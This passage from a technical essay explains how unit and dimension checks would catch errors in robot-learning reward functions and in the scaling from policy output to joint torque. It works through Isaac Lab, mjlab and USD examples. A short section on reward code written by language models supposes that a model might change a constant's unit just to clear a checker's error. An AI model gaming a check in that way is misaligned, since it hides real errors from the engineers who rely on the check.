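| r·θ used as a length (correct) | accepts | accepts | rejects until divided by 1 rad |

If a dimension-only check treated angle as a base dimension, it would catch the mistakes with hertz and torque. It would still accept degrees in place of radians, because both measure angles.

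McKeever (2022) instead distinguishes torque from energy by letting a quantity have a name, such as "Torque" or "Work", in addition to its unit. The checker rejects the addition of quantities with different names. McKeever's rules leave the product of two named quantities unnamed, because the checker can't determine what its name should be, and an unnamed quantity can be added to a named one if their units match. The checker would therefore accept a sum that adds work to force times lever arm, which is a torque. To prevent this, McKeever wants programmers to put each such multiplication inside a function that declares the name of its result.

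### Units with an offset

Multiplying by a factor, the only kind of conversion considered so far, can't convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the two scales have their zeros at different temperatures. If two motors are each at 30 °C, adding the readings gives 60 °C. Adding the same readings in Fahrenheit gives 86 + 86 = 172 °F, which is about 78 °C. The result depends on the unit, so the addition fails Kennedy's scaling test, but F# accepts it because both inputs have the unit degC.

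Subtracting two temperatures works correctly in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but F# gives the result the same type as a thermometer reading, which is `float<degC>` for Celsius. For example, a motor at 60 °C is 30 Celsius degrees hotter than one at 30 °C, a difference of 54 Fahrenheit degrees. Microsoft's documentation includes a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Applied to the difference of 30 degrees, it returns 86 instead of 54, and the compiler accepts the call. The test `temperature > 0.0<_>` also compiles in either unit, even though zero is a different temperature in each.

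A checker can prevent these mistakes if it has separate types for readings and differences. Subtracting two readings gives a difference, adding a difference to a reading gives a reading, and adding two readings is an error. The Lite3's reward doesn't use motor temperature, but the robot's joint angles have the same structure. Adding the policy's offset to the standing angle gives a target angle, but adding the measured angle to the standing angle is meaningless. All three angles are in radians, so a check of units alone can't distinguish the two sums.

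Decibels are further still from the multiplicative rules because they are logarithmic, and adding two levels in decibels multiplies the underlying quantities.

### Vectors and matrices with mixed units

F# can describe a vector whose entries all have the same unit, such as the three components of the body's velocity. The Lite3's observation mixes units, since its 117 numbers include speeds, angles and rates of rotation. A programmer could store them in a record, where each named field has its own unit, but a program can't multiply a record by a matrix.

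Consider the state of one joint, a vector of its angle q in rad and its speed q̇ in rad/s. A spring pulls the joint back towards zero and changes its speed by 50 rad/s every second for each radian of displacement. Over a control period of 0.02 s, the state changes roughly as follows:

q_new = 1 · q + 0.02 s · q̇

q̇_new = −1 s⁻¹ · q + 1 · q̇

If the joint starts at 0.3 rad and 0.5 rad/s, its new angle is 0.31 rad and its new speed is 0.2 rad/s. The four coefficients form a 2×2 matrix with these units:

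| | Multiplies q (rad) | Multiplies q̇ (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives q_new (rad) | 1 | s |
| Gives q̇_new (rad/s) | s⁻¹ | 1 |

Each entry of a matrix that multiplies a vector has the unit of its output divided by the unit of its input. George Hart, who worked out the theory of such matrices in the 1990s, showed that the multiplication is possible only if the entries' units all follow from one list of output units and one list of input units. A single neural-network layer that turned the Lite3's observation into an action would need a 12×117 matrix, which has 1,404 entries. The units of all these entries follow from 129 units, 12 for the outputs and 117 for the inputs.

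A 2×2 matrix can multiply a vector only if the units on one diagonal have the same product as the units on the other. Here 1·1 equals s·s⁻¹, so the matrix passes. A matrix with metres on one diagonal and seconds on the other fails, because m² does not equal s².

The check catches a common mistake in matrix code, swapping rows and columns. If the two off-diagonal coefficients were swapped, the first line would add −1 s⁻¹ · q̇, which is in rad/s², to an angle in rad. Even a check that compares only dimensions would reject this sum. Without unit types, the code would still run, because a 2×2 matrix has the same shape after the swap.

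*Type Inference for Linear Algebra with Units of Measurement* (Griffioen, 2013) turns Hart's rule into types that a compiler can infer. The type of a matrix names the set of things its rows stand for, the set its columns stand for, and a list of units for each. It uses names because the units may be unknown until the program reads its data. In Griffioen's main example, a recipe, the matrix records 550 g of flour per kilogram of pastry and 700 g of apples per pie. The compiler matches the names of the row and column sets in the usual way and solves the unit equations with Kennedy's algorithm. Given only the formula x·y − y·x, it infers that x and y must be square matrices over the same set, with compatible units. Allen's language also has Hart's matrices, but the programmer must write out the types in full. Whether inference can handle Allen's combination of units, dimensions and conversions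 is an open question.

Some standard operations have no meaning on mixed units, and a checker will reject them. For example, calculating the length of the joint's state vector, √(q² + q̇²), adds rad² to rad²/s². Allen gives a subtler example. The Jacobi rotation, a step in finding the main axes of a symmetric matrix, begins by subtracting one diagonal entry from another. If the matrix describes how a joint's angle and speed vary together, those entries are in rad² and rad²/s², so the subtraction is an error.

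Robot learning programs compute lengths like this whenever they measure the distance between two states. To satisfy the checker, the programmer first divides each entry by a scale in the same unit, such as 0.5 rad for the angle and 5 rad/s for the speed, which leaves pure numbers. The checker would also accept 0.5 rad/s for the speed, although that would make differences in speed count ten times as much.

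## Putting units into a reward function

The terms of a reward function have different units, and the weights have to cancel those units before the terms can be summed. Adding unit types to a reward therefore requires choosing a unit for each weight, and the check is useful only if the programmer chooses these units rather than the checker.

### The units of terms and weights

The code determines the unit of each reward term. The table lists functions from Isaac Lab and mjlab. In the table, the total reward is a pure number, so each weight must have the inverse of its term's unit.

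| Function | What it computes | Unit of the term | Unit of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `track_lin_vel_xy_exp` | exp(−error/std²), where error is the squared velocity error | none | none |
| `joint_torques_l2` | sum of squared torques | N²·m² | N⁻²·m⁻² |
| `joint_acc_l2` | sum of squared joint accelerations | rad²/s⁴ | s⁴/rad² |
| `action_rate_l2` | sum of squared differences between successive actions | rad² | rad⁻² |
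| `joint_pos_limits` | total angle by which joints exceed their limits | rad | rad⁻¹ |
| `electrical_power_cost` | total positive mechanical power | W | W⁻¹ |

The action-rate row is for actions that are angles, as on the Lite3. If the actions were target joint speeds, the term would be in rad²/s².

The units also help explain why the weights differ so much, from −2.0 for vertical velocity on the Lite3 to −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for joint acceleration. A joint that changes speed by 4 rad/s in 0.02 s accelerates at 200 rad/s², which squares to 40,000, so even a weight of −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ gives a penalty of 0.01.

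### Why an inferred weight makes the check empty

A programmer could label the measurements and leave the units of the weights to type inference. In F#, a general penalty function would look like this:

`let penalty (w: float<_>) (x: float<_>) : float = w * x * x`

The function is unit-polymorphic. It accepts an x in any unit u, as long as w is in u⁻². When the program calls it with the joint torques, the checker solves w · N²·m² = 1 and correctly infers that w is in N⁻²·m⁻².

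If the programmer passes the joint speeds by mistake, the equation becomes w · rad²·s⁻² = 1. The checker then infers that the weight is in s²/rad² and accepts the program without detecting the error.

The same thing can happen to any term. Every unit has an inverse, so w · u = 1 has a solution whatever u is. The Lite3's reward has fourteen terms, each with its own weight, which gives fourteen equations with a separate unknown in each. A checker that infers the weights' units can solve them all no matter what the terms measure. A check that compares only dimensions fails in the same way.

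Leaving the weights as bare constants is no better. F# treats −1e-5 as a pure number, so it rejects the torque penalty even when the programmer used the right variable. The quickest way to make the program compile is to strip the unit from the torque, but then the compiler accepts the wrong variable too.

Inference does still catch some errors inside a term, before the outer weight applies. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to another framework for legged robots, includes a stability reward that computes

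exp(−(tilt + height error + 0.1 × rotation error) / 0.5)

The tilt is a pure number, the height error is in m² and the rotation error is in rad²/s². A checker could infer that the 0.1 has units of s²/rad², which would make the rotation term a pure number. But the height error has no coefficient, so the checker has to reject the sum of a pure number and an area.

The code works as long as heights are in metres. For a body that is 5 cm too low but otherwise steady, the squared height error is 0.0025 and the reward is 0.995. In centimetres, the squared error would be 25 and the reward almost zero. To pass the unit check, the programmer would divide the squared error by the square of a tolerance, such as 5 cm. This would also show how little the original formula penalizes height errors.

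The same guide suggests penalising movement only when the length of a three-number command is below 0.2. If the third number is a turning rate, as in Isaac Lab, this length also mixes units, and either kind of check would reject it. The rule may work well in practice, but it treats 0.2 m/s and 0.2 rad/s as equally close to standing still, and the programmer may not have considered whether they are.

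### Taking weights from acceptable physical values

For the check to catch a wrong term, the weight's unit has to come from somewhere other than the term. Control engineers have a convenient source. A linear quadratic regulator is a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control inputs over time, much like the penalties in a walking reward. Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, recommends Bryson's rule as a simple way to choose the weights:

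weight = 1 / (maximum acceptable value)²

Each term then equals 1 when its quantity reaches the largest acceptable value. Hespanha notes that this matters most when the choice of units makes the variables very different in size.

Suppose a designer decides that 30 N·m is the most torque a joint should normally exert. The weight is then 1/(30 N·m)², or about 0.0011 N⁻²·m⁻², and its unit follows from the 30 N·m, so the designer doesn't have to work it out. If the program multiplies this weight by squared joint speeds instead of squared torques, the result is not a pure number, and even a dimension-only check rejects it. If the torques are in newton-centimetres, the penalty is 10,000 times too large, and only a unit-level check catches the error.

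Existing weights don't follow the rule closely. Working backwards from the weights of Han and colleagues, the height penalty reaches 1 when the body is a full metre from its target height, which nobody would call acceptable for a robot dog. The acceleration penalty reaches 1 at 2,000 rad/s². These weights combine a physical scale with a judgement about how much the term matters. A programmer can separate the two:

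weight = −k / (acceptable value)²

Here k is a pure number that sets the priority of the term. With an acceptable torque of 30 N·m, the printed torque weight of −10⁻⁵ corresponds to k = 0.009. The designer can still tune k by trial and error without changing any units. Hespanha expects such tuning and says Bryson's rule is often just a starting point. For reinforcement learning, a reply in an NVIDIA developer forum thread, *How to calculate the value of “reward_scale”*, similarly says that the relative sizes of the weights matter and that experience and simulation should guide the tuning.

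An engineering document may already list the acceptable values. MathWorks describes a tool that generates reward code from the specification of a conventional controller. In its example, the specification limits a torque to ±78.54 N·m. Bryson's rule would give the squared torque a weight of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ N⁻²·m⁻².

Scales can also come from the robot. Charvet and colleagues make states and actions dimensionless by dividing them by combinations of length, mass and gravity. For a walking robot, mass × gravity × leg length gives a natural torque scale, about 35 N·m for a 12 kg robot with 0.3 m legs. Their method leaves the reward's units unresolved, though, because it converts the state back to ordinary units before computing the reward.

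Their paper also shows how easy it is to get such scales wrong. It gives the dimensionless angular speed of a pendulum as θ̇√(g/L), where g is gravity and L is the length, but that quantity has units of s⁻². The correct formula is θ̇√(L/g). If the pendulum becomes four times longer, the correct value doubles, while the printed one halves. A dimension-only check would reject the printed formula if the programmer had declared the result dimensionless.

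Declaring a weight's unit catches errors only as long as the declaration stays independent of the term the weight multiplies. If a programmer gets an error message and changes the weight's unit until the message disappears, the error remains but is no longer reported. It is safer to keep the acceptable values in a separate file and require a reason for any change.

### Norms, squares and copied weights

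Isaac Lab's `body_lin_acc_l2` term, which penalises the acceleration of the robot's body parts, could easily mislead someone who chooses weights this way. Most functions in the reward library whose names end in `_l2` return a sum of squares, but this one adds up the unsquared magnitudes of the accelerations, so its result is in m/s² rather than m²/s⁴.

The name is defensible, since mathematicians use "L2 norm" for the unsquared magnitude of a vector. Isaac Lab's descriptions also distinguish "L2 squared kernel" from "L2-kernel". But Isaac Orbit, the framework's predecessor, already had the same function and also used "L2-kernel" for a squared height error.

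Suppose a designer considers 10 m/s² acceptable and declares a weight of 1/(10 m/s²)² = 0.01 s⁴/m². If one body part accelerates at 20 m/s², the designer expects a penalty of 4, but the function returns 20 m/s² instead of its square, so the penalty is 0.2. This penalty has the unit s²/m when it should be dimensionless, so a dimension-only check rejects the program. A checker that inferred the weight's unit would assign it s²/m and accept the program.

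Copying weights between libraries carries the same risk. The torque penalty in UniLab, another robot-learning library, is the sum of the absolute torques, in N·m. With twelve joints at 5 N·m each, it returns 60, whereas a sum of squared torques returns 300. Someone who copies a weight of −10⁻⁵ from a squared term into UniLab gets a penalty one-fifth as large at these torques. Both kinds of check catch this if the copied weight keeps its unit of N⁻²·m⁻².

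Action-rate weights are hard to compare between robots because an action can have a different unit or scale on each. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, which describes the training of a humanoid called Asimov, gives a weight of −1.0 for the action-rate penalty, while the LeggedGym-Ex guide uses −0.01 in its example. The two teams may want different amounts of smoothness, and their control periods may differ. But if an action of 1 means one radian on one robot and a quarter of a radian on the other, the same weight on the squared action change penalizes the same change in radians 16 times as much on the second robot.

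Declared weights would not have caught a bug in mjlab's electrical power penalty. According to mjlab's *Changelog*, the penalty was wrong for any motor with a gear ratio other than 1 until version 1.3.0 (April 2026) corrected it. The old code multiplied the force on the motor's side of the gears by the speed on the joint's side. With a ratio of 10, a motor torque of 0.5 N·m gives a joint torque of 5 N·m. At a joint speed of 2 rad/s, the true power is 10 W, but the old formula gives 1 W. Both results are in watts, so both kinds of check accept both formulas. A programmer could expose the error by declaring motor radians and joint radians as separate units and each torque in joules per radian of its own side, but few would do that before they had encountered the bug.

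### Exponential kernels

A velocity-tracking term has the form exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the error and σ is the tolerance that Isaac Lab calls `std`. The result should be a pure number, so the outer weight has no unit to cancel. A unit error in e can still go undetected if the checker infers the unit of σ, because it will give σ whatever unit e has.

Suppose the robot should turn at a commanded rate, its error is 0.25 rad/s, and the tolerance is 0.5 rad/s. The term is exp(−0.25) = 0.78. Degrees can enter this formula in two ways:

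| Error | Tolerance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 rad/s | 0.5 rad/s | 0.78 |
| 14.3 deg/s | 0.5 rad/s | practically 0 |
| 0.25 rad/s | 28.6 deg/s | 0.9999 |

If only the error is in degrees, nearly every attempt gets no reward, so the policy gets no guidance about turning. If only the tolerance is in degrees, the reward is almost perfect whatever the robot does. A robot that ignores a command to turn at 1 rad/s still gets a reward of 0.9988. The second mistake may be harder to notice because the tracking score in the training log is high.

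A dimension-only check accepts both mistakes because both quantities are rates of rotation. A unit-level check rejects them if the checker has a separate unit for degrees and the programmer has declared the unit of each quantity.

Checking dimensions alone can also catch a tolerance copied between libraries that define it differently. LeggedGym-Ex divides the squared error by `tracking_sigma` without squaring it, so `tracking_sigma` is in m²/s², whereas Isaac Lab's `std` is in m/s. Copying a `std` of 0.5 m/s into `tracking_sigma` loosens the tolerance to about 0.71 m/s, and the reward for an error of 0.5 m/s becomes 0.61 instead of 0.37. If the copied value keeps its unit of m/s, the exponent has units of m/s instead of being dimensionless, and the checker rejects the expression.

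Bare constants can also look identical when their units differ. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces Isaac Lab's configuration for the H1 humanoid, in which `std` is written as 0.5 both for forward speed, where it means 0.5 m/s, and for turning rate, where it means 0.5 rad/s.

### Time as a dimension

Multiplying each term by the control period Δt, as mjlab does by default, also multiplies its unit by seconds. Each weight then needs an extra factor of s⁻¹ to keep the total a pure number. A tracking weight of 1 s⁻¹ then means that perfect tracking adds a reward of 1 per second. The LeggedGym-Ex guide similarly tells users to choose weights as if a step lasted one second.

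Multiplying a tracking reward by Δt makes its totals comparable across control rates, but this is not true of some other terms in mjlab. The first four rows below assume that the framework multiplies every term by Δt. The discount, in the last row, does not depend on this.

| Quantity | At 50 Hz | At 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect tracking, weight 1 | 1 per second | 1 per second |
| A fall, weight −200 | −4 | −1 |
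| A landing with 0.2 s of extra air time, weight 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Action-rate penalty for a target moving at 1 rad/s, weight −1 | −0.0004 per second | −0.000025 per second |
| Horizon for a discount of 0.99 per step | 2 s | 0.5 s |

The weight of −200 is the H1's penalty for ending an episode early, usually by falling. A higher control rate shrinks the reward or penalty applied at each step. Tracking rewards make up for this by accruing over more steps, but the penalty for a fall is applied only once, so it shrinks. The H1's two tracking terms together add at most 2 per second, so the penalty for a fall cancels two seconds of perfect tracking at 50 Hz but only half a second at 200 Hz. A fall also loses the robot the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, which makes the smaller penalty matter less.

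A term's unit doesn't show whether the term applies at every step or only once. mjlab's `is_alive`, which applies at every step, and `is_terminated`, which applies once, both return a plain 0 or 1. The weight's unit can expose the problem. If the designer declares the penalty weight as −4 per fall, a pure number, the framework multiplies it by Δt and gets a result in seconds, so a dimension-only check rejects adding it to the other terms. But if the designer gives every weight the unit s⁻¹ out of habit, the check accepts the program.

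In mjlab, a single setting turns multiplication by Δt on or off for all terms. A designer who leaves it on can write the fall weight as −4/Δt, which is −200 s⁻¹ at 50 Hz and −800 s⁻¹ at 200 Hz. A cleaner design would list the continuous terms separately and multiply only those by Δt.

Isaac Lab's `feet_air_time` function gives a reward once, when a foot lands, for the time it spent in the air beyond a threshold. The H1 configuration uses a variant for two-legged robots, `feet_air_time_positive_biped`, which gives a reward at every step while exactly one foot is on the ground. Both functions return seconds. Under Δt scaling, the biped variant needs a weight in s⁻². For `feet_air_time`, a designer would naturally declare a weight in s⁻¹, meaning reward per second of extra air time. Multiplying the weighted reward by Δt then gives a result in seconds, which a dimension-only check rejects.

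Isaac Lab's `action_rate_l2` squares the difference between successive actions without dividing by Δt, although Isaac Lab describes it as a penalty on the actions' rate of change. If a joint's target angle moves steadily at 1 rad/s, it changes by 0.02 rad per step at 50 Hz and by 0.005 rad at 200 Hz. The squared difference is therefore 16 times smaller at 200 Hz, and scaling each step's penalty by Δt preserves that factor in the total per second. Without scaling, the total would be only 4 times smaller, because there are four times as many steps. With scaling, mjlab's `action_acc_l2`, which uses differences of differences, falls by a factor of 256 from 50 Hz to 200 Hz for a smoothly accelerating target.

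To expose this, the designer must declare an acceptable speed for the target, in rad/s. Bryson's rule, with the extra s⁻¹ for Δt scaling, then gives a weight in s/rad². Multiplying that weight by the squared difference, in rad², and by Δt leaves s², so a dimension-only check rejects the formula. Dividing each difference by Δt fixes it.

But dividing by Δt isn't always the right fix. If the policy's output jitters randomly by about 0.1 rad at every step, the differences between steps are just as large at 200 Hz, and the original term with Δt scaling penalises the jitter equally per second at both rates. Dividing by Δt would make the penalty 16 times larger at 200 Hz. A designer who wants to limit the jump at each step can declare an acceptable jump in radians, and the check then accepts the original code.

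**Potential-based terms** reward an improvement in some score of the robot's state, such as how upright it is, by adding the change in the score to the reward at each step. If the score rises by 1 over an episode, these changes add up to about 1 at any control rate, apart from discounting. Multiplying them by Δt would reduce the total to 0.02 at 50 Hz and 0.005 at 200 Hz. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that such terms already contain Δt implicitly. If the score and the weight are pure numbers, a dimension-only check rejects the extra factor.

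The same study varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their normal values and found that potential-based terms gave much more consistent results than ordinary ones. This consistency makes tuning easier, but it could also make a modest unit error harder to notice in the robot's gait.

**Discount.** Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count less. This gives the policy an effective time horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, which last 2 s at 50 Hz and 0.5 s at 200 Hz. A reward 2 s away keeps 37% of its value at 50 Hz and 2% at 200 Hz.

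No unit check can object to a bare 0.99, because it is a valid pure number at any control rate. The designer has to declare the horizon T in seconds and let the program compute

γ = exp(−Δt/T)

For a horizon of 2 s, the formula gives 0.990 at 50 Hz and 0.9975 at 200 Hz. A dimension-only check rejects the formula if the programmer forgets to divide by T, and a unit-level check rejects it if Δt is in milliseconds and T is in seconds.

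Some timing errors would still go undetected. mjlab has two time steps, one for the simulated physics and a longer one for the policy, set to 2 ms and 20 ms in the example in its code. Using the physics step in place of the policy step would make every reward ten times smaller, and both kinds of check would miss this error because the two steps are durations in seconds.

### Rewards written by language models

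Language models may soon write much of this code. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot task and asked it to write the reward function. Their system trained a policy with each candidate reward, returned a summary of the results to GPT-4, and asked for improvements. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks tested. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) treats *Eureka* as the standard example of this approach, and *Text2Touch* (2025), which trains robot hands with touch sensors, reuses most of *Eureka*'s prompt.

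Eureka's prompt requires a named "temperature" constant for every term that the model transforms with a function such as exp, but it doesn't require a unit. In a published example for a hand that rotates an object, the model wrote a distance reward of exp(−10 × distance). The 10 is in m⁻¹ and gives a tolerance of 10 cm. The program also contains a bare speed threshold of 0.5, in rad/s, and a bare 5.0, in s/rad. Each transformed term is a pure number, so the outer weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 don't cause unit problems. As with human-written kernels, a checker would have to look at the constants inside the exponentials.

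The same example has an error that no unit check would catch, because all the units cancel. Its penalty for fast rotation is exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above the threshold, which shrinks as the object spins faster. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.61 at 0.6 rad/s and 0.0006 at 2 rad/s.

Later systems put more effort into the weights but treat them as plain numbers. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches through a tree of candidate rewards, and one of its search moves asks the model to adjust only the weights and other parameters based on training results. Three other systems use more specific rules, and each would respond differently to a unit error.

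*ERFSL* (2026) calculates typical values of the terms before training and chooses initial weights that bring them to the same scale. This resembles Bryson's rule, but with typical values instead of acceptable ones. If a squared height error is in cm² instead of m², the term is 10,000 times larger, so its initial weight should be 10,000 times smaller. The product of the weight and the term is still right, so nobody notices the error, but the weight will be wrong if someone copies it into a program that uses metres. Rescaling also can't fix an exponential term whose value is practically zero.

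*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight of each reward term by combining the language model's assessment of the term with the correlation between that term and the robot's performance during training. Correlation doesn't change when every value of a term is 10,000 times larger, so this part of the weight can't compensate for a wrong unit. The system can still recover, because the model receives the training results and may rewrite a term whose scale looks unsuitable, but only after a training run with the faulty reward. On three test tasks, leaving the weights to the model alone reduced average performance to 64% of the full system's, although results on one of the tasks varied widely between runs.

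*SUN* (2026) prompts the model to choose weights "by semantic role, not performance", and the program divides the reward by the sum of the weights. Weights can be added only if they all have the same unit, so a checker would reject the sum if one weight were in N⁻²·m⁻² and another in s²/m². The design works if every term is already a pure number, with the physical scales in the functions that compute the terms instead of in the weights.

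Unit checks would fit easily into such systems. Both Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues already return error messages to the model when its code fails to run, and they could return unit errors the same way. Each search in their experiments involves about 80 training runs, so rejecting a faulty candidate before training would save time. Liu and colleagues also have the model write a specification for each term, with the names and types of its inputs, before it writes the code. That specification could also include units.

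But a language model may change the constant's unit just to clear the error message. The acceptable torques, speeds and tolerances should therefore come from a person or a data sheet, in a file that the model can read but not edit.

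## Putting units into an action specification

The reward is used only during training, but the calculation that turns the policy's output into torque runs at every control period for as long as the robot is in use. This calculation is only a few lines long, yet most of its constants come from files that other programs wrote, and those files often omit units.

### From network output to joint torque

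In mjlab's *Actions*, a page of its documentation, the framework multiplies each raw output by a scale and then adds an offset, usually the joint's default angle. The network can then work with numbers in a range such as −1 to 1. NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim* uses the same formula for the H1 humanoid:

q_des = q_default + scale × a

The H1's scale is 0.5 and its elbows' default angle is 0.52 rad. For a humanoid with the same default pose, NVIDIA's *Reviewing Configuration Data* gives the elbow a stiffness of 40 and a damping of 10. Suppose the network outputs 0.2 for an elbow that is at its default angle and moving at 0.05 rad/s.

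| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | a | 0.2 (no unit) |
| Scaled output | 0.5 rad × 0.2 | 0.1 rad |
| Target angle | 0.52 rad + 0.1 rad | 0.62 rad |
| Angle error | 0.62 rad − 0.52 rad | 0.1 rad |
| Spring part | 40 N·m/rad × 0.1 rad | 4 N·m |
| Damper part | 10 N·m·s/rad × 0.05 rad/s | 0.5 N·m |
| Torque | 4 N·m − 0.5 N·m | 3.5 N·m |

In the torque formula, K_p multiplies an angle and K_d multiplies a joint speed, and both products must be torques. K_p is therefore in N·m/rad and K_d is in N·m·s/rad. If a programmer swaps the gains, the products come out in N·m·s and N·m/s, and both kinds of check reject the subtraction.

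The scale is easier to get wrong. NVIDIA says to multiply the output by it, and a program that omits this step sets the elbow's target to 0.72 rad instead of 0.62. If radians are treated as bare numbers, every check accepts this error. If the radian is a declared unit, a unit check rejects the program for adding a pure number to an angle. A dimension-only check also catches the error if it counts angle as a dimension. Labelling radians takes little work here because both gains are already expressed per radian, so the formulas need no extra division by 1 rad. In the Lite3's formula, the action is itself an angle, so the scale is an unwritten 1 rad.

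mjlab can also clip an action, and it does so after adding the offset, so the limits are angles. Someone thinking of the raw output might enter −1 and 1. With the H1's default knee angle of 0.79 rad, outputs between −1 and 1 put the target between 0.29 and 1.29 rad, and this clip would cut off everything above 1 rad. A check with labelled radians rejects the bare limits.

One Isaac Lab action type is awkward for any unit system because the unit of its scale depends on another setting. In *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.actions.actions_cfg*, `JointPositionToLimitsActionCfg` by default applies the scale and then maps −1 and 1 to the joint's lower and upper limits. The limits are in radians, so the scale is a pure number. If the user turns this mapping off, the scale has to be in radians. F# can't make the unit of one field depend on the value of a Boolean field, so the programmer would have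 to split this into two configuration types.

### Degrees and radians in the gains

A stiffness of 40 N·m/rad equals 0.698 N·m/deg. NVIDIA lists both figures for the elbow because Isaac Lab, where the policy trains, uses radians, while the robot file that Isaac Sim reads uses degrees. Reading a gain in the wrong unit changes the torque by a factor of 180/π, or about 57.3.

| Stiffness as stored | Unit the program assumes | Torque for an error of 0.1 rad |
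|---|---|---|
| 40 N·m/rad | per radian | 4 N·m |
| 40 N·m/rad | per degree | 229 N·m |
| 0.698 N·m/deg | per degree | 4 N·m |
| 0.698 N·m/deg | per radian | 0.07 N·m |

At 229 N·m, the elbow lurches towards its target. The joint's torque limit is 300 N·m, but the spring term alone doesn't reach it until the error is 0.13 rad.

With a torque of only 0.07 N·m, the arm sags. Suppose it takes 2 N·m to hold the forearm up. With the correct stiffness, the joint settles 0.05 rad (about 3 degrees) below its target. With the faulty stiffness, the spring would supply 2 N·m only when the joint was 2.9 rad (164 degrees) below its target, so the forearm drops until it hangs or hits its end stop.

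The damping usually comes from the same file and has the same error, so the limp arm also swings. NVIDIA's *Gain Tuner Extension* gives the formula for the damping ratio, which is above 1 for a joint that returns to its target without overshooting. For a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², the correct gains give a ratio of 2.5, and gains that are both 57.3 times too small give 0.33. NVIDIA's deployment guide includes a video of an H1 whose arms shake because their stiffness and damping are too low, although it doesn't attribute the shaking to a unit error.

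Training can hide the mistake. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal) argues that a robot's effective stiffness comes from the policy's learned reactions together with the gains. A policy trained with 0.698 N·m/rad could therefore learn to hold the forearm up by aiming 2.9 rad above it. With a scale of 0.5 rad, that takes an output of 5.7, which is possible if nothing limits the output. The robot would look fine in simulation, but on a real robot with the correct stiffness of 40 N·m/rad, the same target would call for 115 N·m.

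A dimension-only check accepts both faulty readings because each gain is a torque divided by an angle. A unit-level check rejects them if it has a unit for degrees. Radians can be labelled or unlabelled, because a stray "deg" remains in the torque's unit either way.

Hand conversion is also error-prone because angles and gains convert in opposite directions. Converting from radians to degrees increases the elbow's angle value from 0.52 to 29.79 but decreases its stiffness value. Someone who multiplies the stiffness by 57.3 deg/rad gets 2,292 N·m·deg/rad². In a field for N·m/deg, a unit-level check rejects this result, but a dimension-only check accepts it.

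### Where degrees meet radians

The degrees come from Universal Scene Description (USD), the 3D scene file format that Isaac Sim uses to store its robots. Pixar explains that another part of USD already gave angular velocity in degrees per second, so the physics extension adopted degrees to stay consistent. PhysX, the physics engine, works in radians, according to NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Conventions*. The same page gives the unit of angular stiffness as kg·m²/(s²·angle), without specifying whether the angle is in degrees or radians.

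OpenUSD's *UsdPhysicsDriveAPI Class Reference* gives units for a joint's stiffness, damping, target angle and target speed, but declares each as a plain `float`. A loader with unit types could attach N·m/deg to every angular stiffness it reads, and the checker would then require a conversion before the value reached a field in N·m/rad. The angular unit would need to be declared correctly only once to cover all USD files.

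Length and mass are harder because Pixar's format allows each file to use different units. In a file that measures length in centimetres, the elbow's stiffness is 6,981 instead of 0.698, since torque contains length squared. No static check can determine the file's units from the program text, so the loader has to read them and convert at run time.

Isaac Lab's loading code does convert the angle units. In the GitHub discussion *PD gains use different units in Isaac Lab and USD*, Wang-Haitong reports that if the user leaves stiffness and damping unset, Isaac Lab multiplies the values in the USD file by 180/π, which correctly turns 0.698 into 40. But if someone reads 0.698 in Isaac Sim and types it into Isaac Lab, Isaac Lab doesn't convert it. Wang-Haitong asked for a note in the documentation because the resulting problems are hard to debug.

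Another user may have had the same problem. In *Implicit Actuator doesn't work as Isaac Sim Joint Drive*, arambarricalvoj entered the stiffness and damping from the manufacturer's USD file into Isaac Lab, and the arm fell under its own weight, although it worked in Isaac Sim. The reported solution was to change the stiffness and damping. A factor of 57.3 would explain this, but so might another difference between the two setups.

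Unit labels that no program reads can stay wrong for a long time. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.sim.schemas* correctly gives angular stiffness in N·m/rad, but for sliding joints it equates kg·m/s², which is a newton, with N/m, which is kg/s². The entry for linear damping has the same extra metre. Even a dimension-only check would reject both equations. In *Target Velocity in Drive component*, a support thread on NVIDIA's forum, a comment in the sample code gives a joint's target velocity in radians per second, but the text below it gives degrees per second. The USD setting is in degrees per second, so a user who follows the comment and enters 2 for 2 rad/s gets 0.035 rad/s.

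Isaac Sim's current tool for editing gains shows units in its column headers, but they depend on the physics engine. A rotating joint's gains appear per degree under PhysX and per radian under Newton, an alternative engine, so the same elbow's stiffness appears as 0.698 or 40. The tool also lets the user enter one value for several rows at once, and if the selection contains both rotating and sliding joints, it labels the unit "mixed". Under PhysX, an entry of 40 then means 40 N·m/deg for a rotating joint and 40 N/m for a sliding one, so a version with unit types would have to reject the entry.

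A program can handle both sliding and rotating joints with one unit-polymorphic definition if torque is in joules per radian. If the joint's position has any unit u, the motor's effort is in J/u, the stiffness in J/u² and the damping in J·s/u². Setting u to metres gives newtons, N/m and N·s/m, and setting it to radians gives the corresponding angular units. The programmer writes the control formula once, and the checker still rejects an angular gain on a sliding joint.

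### The exported policy

A policy trained in Isaac Lab comes with a settings file, env.yaml, which gives the H1's scale as `0.5` and its knee stiffness as `200.0`. Like the AMD file, it passes numbers without units from one program to another. In *Units and wrapping of joint_pos_rel*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who wants to run an exported policy on real motors asks whether its angles are in radians.

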